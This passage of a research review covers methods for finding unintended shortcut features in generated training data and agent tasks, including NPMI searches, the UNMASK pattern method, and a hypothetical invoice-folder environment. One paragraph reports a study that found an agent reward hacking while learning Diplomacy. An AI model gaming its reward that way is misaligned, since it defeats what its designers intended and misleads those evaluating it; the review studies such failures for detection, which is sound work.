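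Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, because a text that mentions dogs often mentions pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore embed the labels and keep only pairs whose labels have unrelated meanings. This makes the list short enough to read, but it could also hide shortcuts between related labels. If every clinic task needed the appointment-booking tool, an agent could learn to book an appointment whenever a task mentioned a clinic. The filter would probably drop that pair, because clinics and appointments are related.

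To test the search, the team planted ten generated texts among 990 from a large general collection. In one version the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and in another they explained the rules of baseball in slang. The search recovered the planted pairings. A language model asked to list correlations in the same texts was unreliable, and its findings changed when the team shuffled the texts. In a larger test, the team gave the language model 10,000 texts, 1% of them planted, in ten batches of 1,000. It listed the slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

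The team already knew what it had planted and used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs. Someone searching for an unknown feature would have to read through the list and judge each pair. The team also analysed 10,000 real examples used to train Tulu-3, a language model with public training data. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The responses to these mathematics problems ended with "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data, and it is unclear whether anyone intended Tulu-3 to learn it.

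Tulu-3 did learn the phrase, and not only for mathematics. It was most likely to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes did so even when such a problem was about programming. Jiang and colleagues' comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never wrote it. The language model that listed correlations had missed this correlation. The search, which had no planted answer, found a generator's habit in training data, and further tests showed that the trained model had picked it up. However, the habit was harmless and the training was by imitation.

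Agent tasks are longer than these texts, which had to be under 2,048 tokens. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) handled this by splitting long records into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. They studied an agent's behavior as it learned the board game Diplomacy and looked for features that became more or less common during training. They found faults in the environment and a case of reward hacking, in which the agent earned reward in a way the designers had not intended.

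However, their results give reason to be cautious about long lists of features. They tested whether knowing about a feature helped a language model tell early training from late. It helped for 45% of individual features and 90% of groups of features with similar meanings. But in a study with people, even features that seemed interesting and helpful could hurt performance on a practical task. A reviewer's sense that a feature explains something is therefore weak evidence that it does.

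### Why a constant feature escapes

None of these correlation tests can find a feature that every task shares. If feature i occurs in all the tasks, p(i) is 1 and p(i, j) equals p(j). The fraction in the NPMI formula is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, whatever the other feature is. The z-test also fails when its baseline is the overall share of each answer, because the tasks with the feature are all the tasks and so match the baseline exactly. If every response in Tulu-3's data had ended with "I hope it is correct", the search for correlations would have missed it.

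Comparing the generated tasks with a second set of texts can expose incidental features they share. Jiang and colleagues compute the share of texts with each feature in both sets and list the features with the largest differences. If all 1,000 generated tasks ask for a file called result.txt and 3% of real requests do, the difference is 97 percentage points, and the feature will be near the top of the list. In INVOICE, the right invoice is the newest in 100% of set A and 50% of real folders, so the comparison will show a difference of 50 points if the features include whether the right invoice is the newest.

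The team checked this on sets with known differences, such as descriptions of films in one genre against those in all others. A judge scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, with an average of 0.75 out of 1 for genre and 0.80 for tone. A language model that described the main difference directly scored 0.90 for genre and 0.78 for tone, so a developer may not need an autoencoder to compare two sets. The autoencoder is more useful for comparing many sets, where it found larger differences at an eighth to half of the cost.

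As with the fidelity and diversity scores for text, the reference set must come from a source other than the generator. Otherwise, both sets will share the generator's recurring features, and the comparison won't reveal them. Real tasks are the best choice, but they differ from generated ones in many harmless ways, and the list will include those differences too.

For some constant features, a known chance rate can replace the reference set. When Mishra and colleagues put every right answer at option A, comparing the questions with each other could not have revealed it, but by chance only a quarter of the answers would be there. Similarly, if the right invoice in a folder of 20 had nothing to do with dates, it would be the newest in 5% of folders, so finding that it is the newest in 1,000 out of 1,000 gives a z-score of 138. A stock phrase has no known chance rate, because the task doesn't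 determine how often it should appear.

### Patterns written as programs

Counting words and concepts is not enough to find a feature that is a relation between two parts of a task. For example, a well-known shortcut in collections like SNLI is to answer "follows" when the two sentences share most of their words, and no single word reveals that. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of tests based on the data alone in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, and add that such tests can't show whether a model uses a feature.

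Their alternative traces a trained model's predictions back to the most influential training examples and the most influential words in those examples. They tried it on film reviews that sometimes include a rating such as 8/10. Replacing the ratings with opposite ones reversed 34% to 38% of the model's verdicts, so the model was using them. The best version of the tracing method placed a rating among its top five words for 99% of the test reviews. The z-test had no ratings in its top five but some in its top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their method used reviews they had chosen for containing ratings. A developer who doesn't already know the feature couldn't select reviews this way.

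Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, keep the statistical test but apply it to short programs, which can express relations such as shared words. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without the answers. It proposes patterns that recur but that the task doesn't logically require, and writes each as a line of code that returns yes or no for any example.
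2. A second model checks that the code does what its description says, and the first model repairs it if not. The program then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and apply to mostly the same examples.
3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and tests whether it goes with a particular answer. Patterns that pass on one part of the data must pass again on the rest.
4. For each remaining pattern, a model edits examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another model checks the meaning.
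5. If the edits significantly lower the trained classifier's probability for the associated answer, the classifier relies on the pattern.

Step 3 uses Fisher's exact test, which accounts for how common each answer is by comparing examples with and without the pattern. The test gives an odds ratio. For example, if 140 of 200 tasks with a pattern have a given answer, the odds of that answer are 140 to 60, or 2.33. If 400 of the 800 tasks without the pattern have the same answer, their odds are 1, so the odds ratio is 2.33. A further correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns that pass.

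On MNLI, a relative of SNLI that covers more kinds of writing, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Repairs and merging reduced these to 172, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best statistical scores. These included known shortcuts, such as associating shared words with "follows" and a negation in the second sentence with "contradicts". BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a version with more thorough training, relied on six. Removing one of these patterns lowered the probability of the associated answer by about 7 to 15 percentage points.

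The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, was the only one for which neither model showed statistically significant reliance. It requires a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, and only 1% of the contradictions have both. Ravuru and Srivastava take this result as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example is weak support because removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average. There may have been too few examples to reach significance.

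Film reviews show more clearly what the editing step adds. The patterns there were words such as "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios of about 5 on average. The team could test 13 of them, and BERT relied on none. The edits had to preserve the verdict, so they replaced or removed a word without making the review less negative or positive, and BERT's prediction hardly changed. This partly answers Eisenstein's objection, because edits that preserve meaning can distinguish a word that expresses the answer, such as "terrible", from one that merely accompanies it, which statistics alone cannot do.

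The patterns can be useful even for features that people have labelled by hand. In one set of internet comments, annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, because classifiers tend to treat such mentions as a sign of abuse. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight groups without using those labels, while ranking single words by pointwise mutual information found only insults. Retraining part of BERT on groups balanced by the patterns raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as with the hand-made labels (70.1%).

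Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Apologetic refusals were associated with one side of the safety comparisons at an odds ratio of 161, and length and formatting dominated another category. In the category for following precise instructions, none of 95 patterns passed. They note that this category may have no incidental features, or may have some that the patterns couldn't express.

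*RewardExplainer* (2026) started from the reward model instead. It proposed explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of responses, tested them by editing the responses, and identified six likely biases. Retraining on examples that contained those biases made the reward model more robust to them. This method would help a developer whose agents are scored by a model. In most of the generated tasks described here, however, a script gives the reward, so the reward is correct and the incidental feature is in the tasks.

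### What a search of INVOICE would need

UNMASK's patterns take only the text of an example as input, and Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK can't find features that are hard to write as rules, such as topic or style. The newest-file rule is easy to write, but checking it requires the dates in the folder and the identity of the file that earns the reward. The developer of a generated environment can get both from the data and the reward check. The pattern is then one line of code that tests whether the date of the right invoice equals the latest date in the folder.

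UNMASK would still have missed it in set A. Fisher's test compares tasks with and without a pattern, and every task in set A has this one. The method also has an optional filter that removes patterns found in nearly every example with a given answer, because they are assumed to be part of the answer's definition. The developer would have to turn off that filter and compare the pattern's rate with chance or with its rate in real folders. Compared with the real rate of 50%, z is 32 for set A and 19 for set B, where the newest invoice is right 80% of the time.

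A program could test for shared features without anyone having to think of dates in particular. For every database, it would check whether the row with the right answer comes first or last, and whether it has the highest or lowest value in each column. With ten columns, that makes 22 tests. The program would detect a generator that always adds the right row at the end, but not a rule that combines two columns or depends on what the agent does during the task.

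Searching more widely produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 1,000 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. The autoencoder's 61,521 features form 1.9 billion pairs, and about 15 of those pairs would reach a z of 5.7 by chance if all of them were independent and common enough. A result that would be overwhelming evidence for one word is therefore weak evidence in a search of that size. Testing the candidates again on fresh tasks removes most false alarms, and fresh tasks are easy to get when the tasks are generated.

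A narrower search may miss the shared feature. A language model that proposes patterns may not flag those common in its own writing, so it seems better to use a different model from the one that wrote the tasks. An autoencoder can detect only the features it learned from its own training data.

The editing step may well be easier for agent tasks than for text. A program can swap two dates in a folder, and the reward check can confirm that the same file is still correct. The developer then runs the agent on both versions, much as Yang and colleagues did with their cues. An agent that succeeds only on the original version is relying on the date. When people checked 100 of UNMASK's edited sentence pairs, six no longer had the right answer. Editing a folder can also change which file is correct, for instance if the task description mentions the month of the bill.

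A literature search found no study that had looked for unknown incidental features in generated environments for training agents. Yang and colleagues planted their cue, Yan and colleagues examined an agent's behaviour in an existing game, and the other studies used text. A first test could follow Jiang and colleagues' design by hiding a rule like the one in set A among 1,000 generated tasks and giving the set to people who don't know what to look for.
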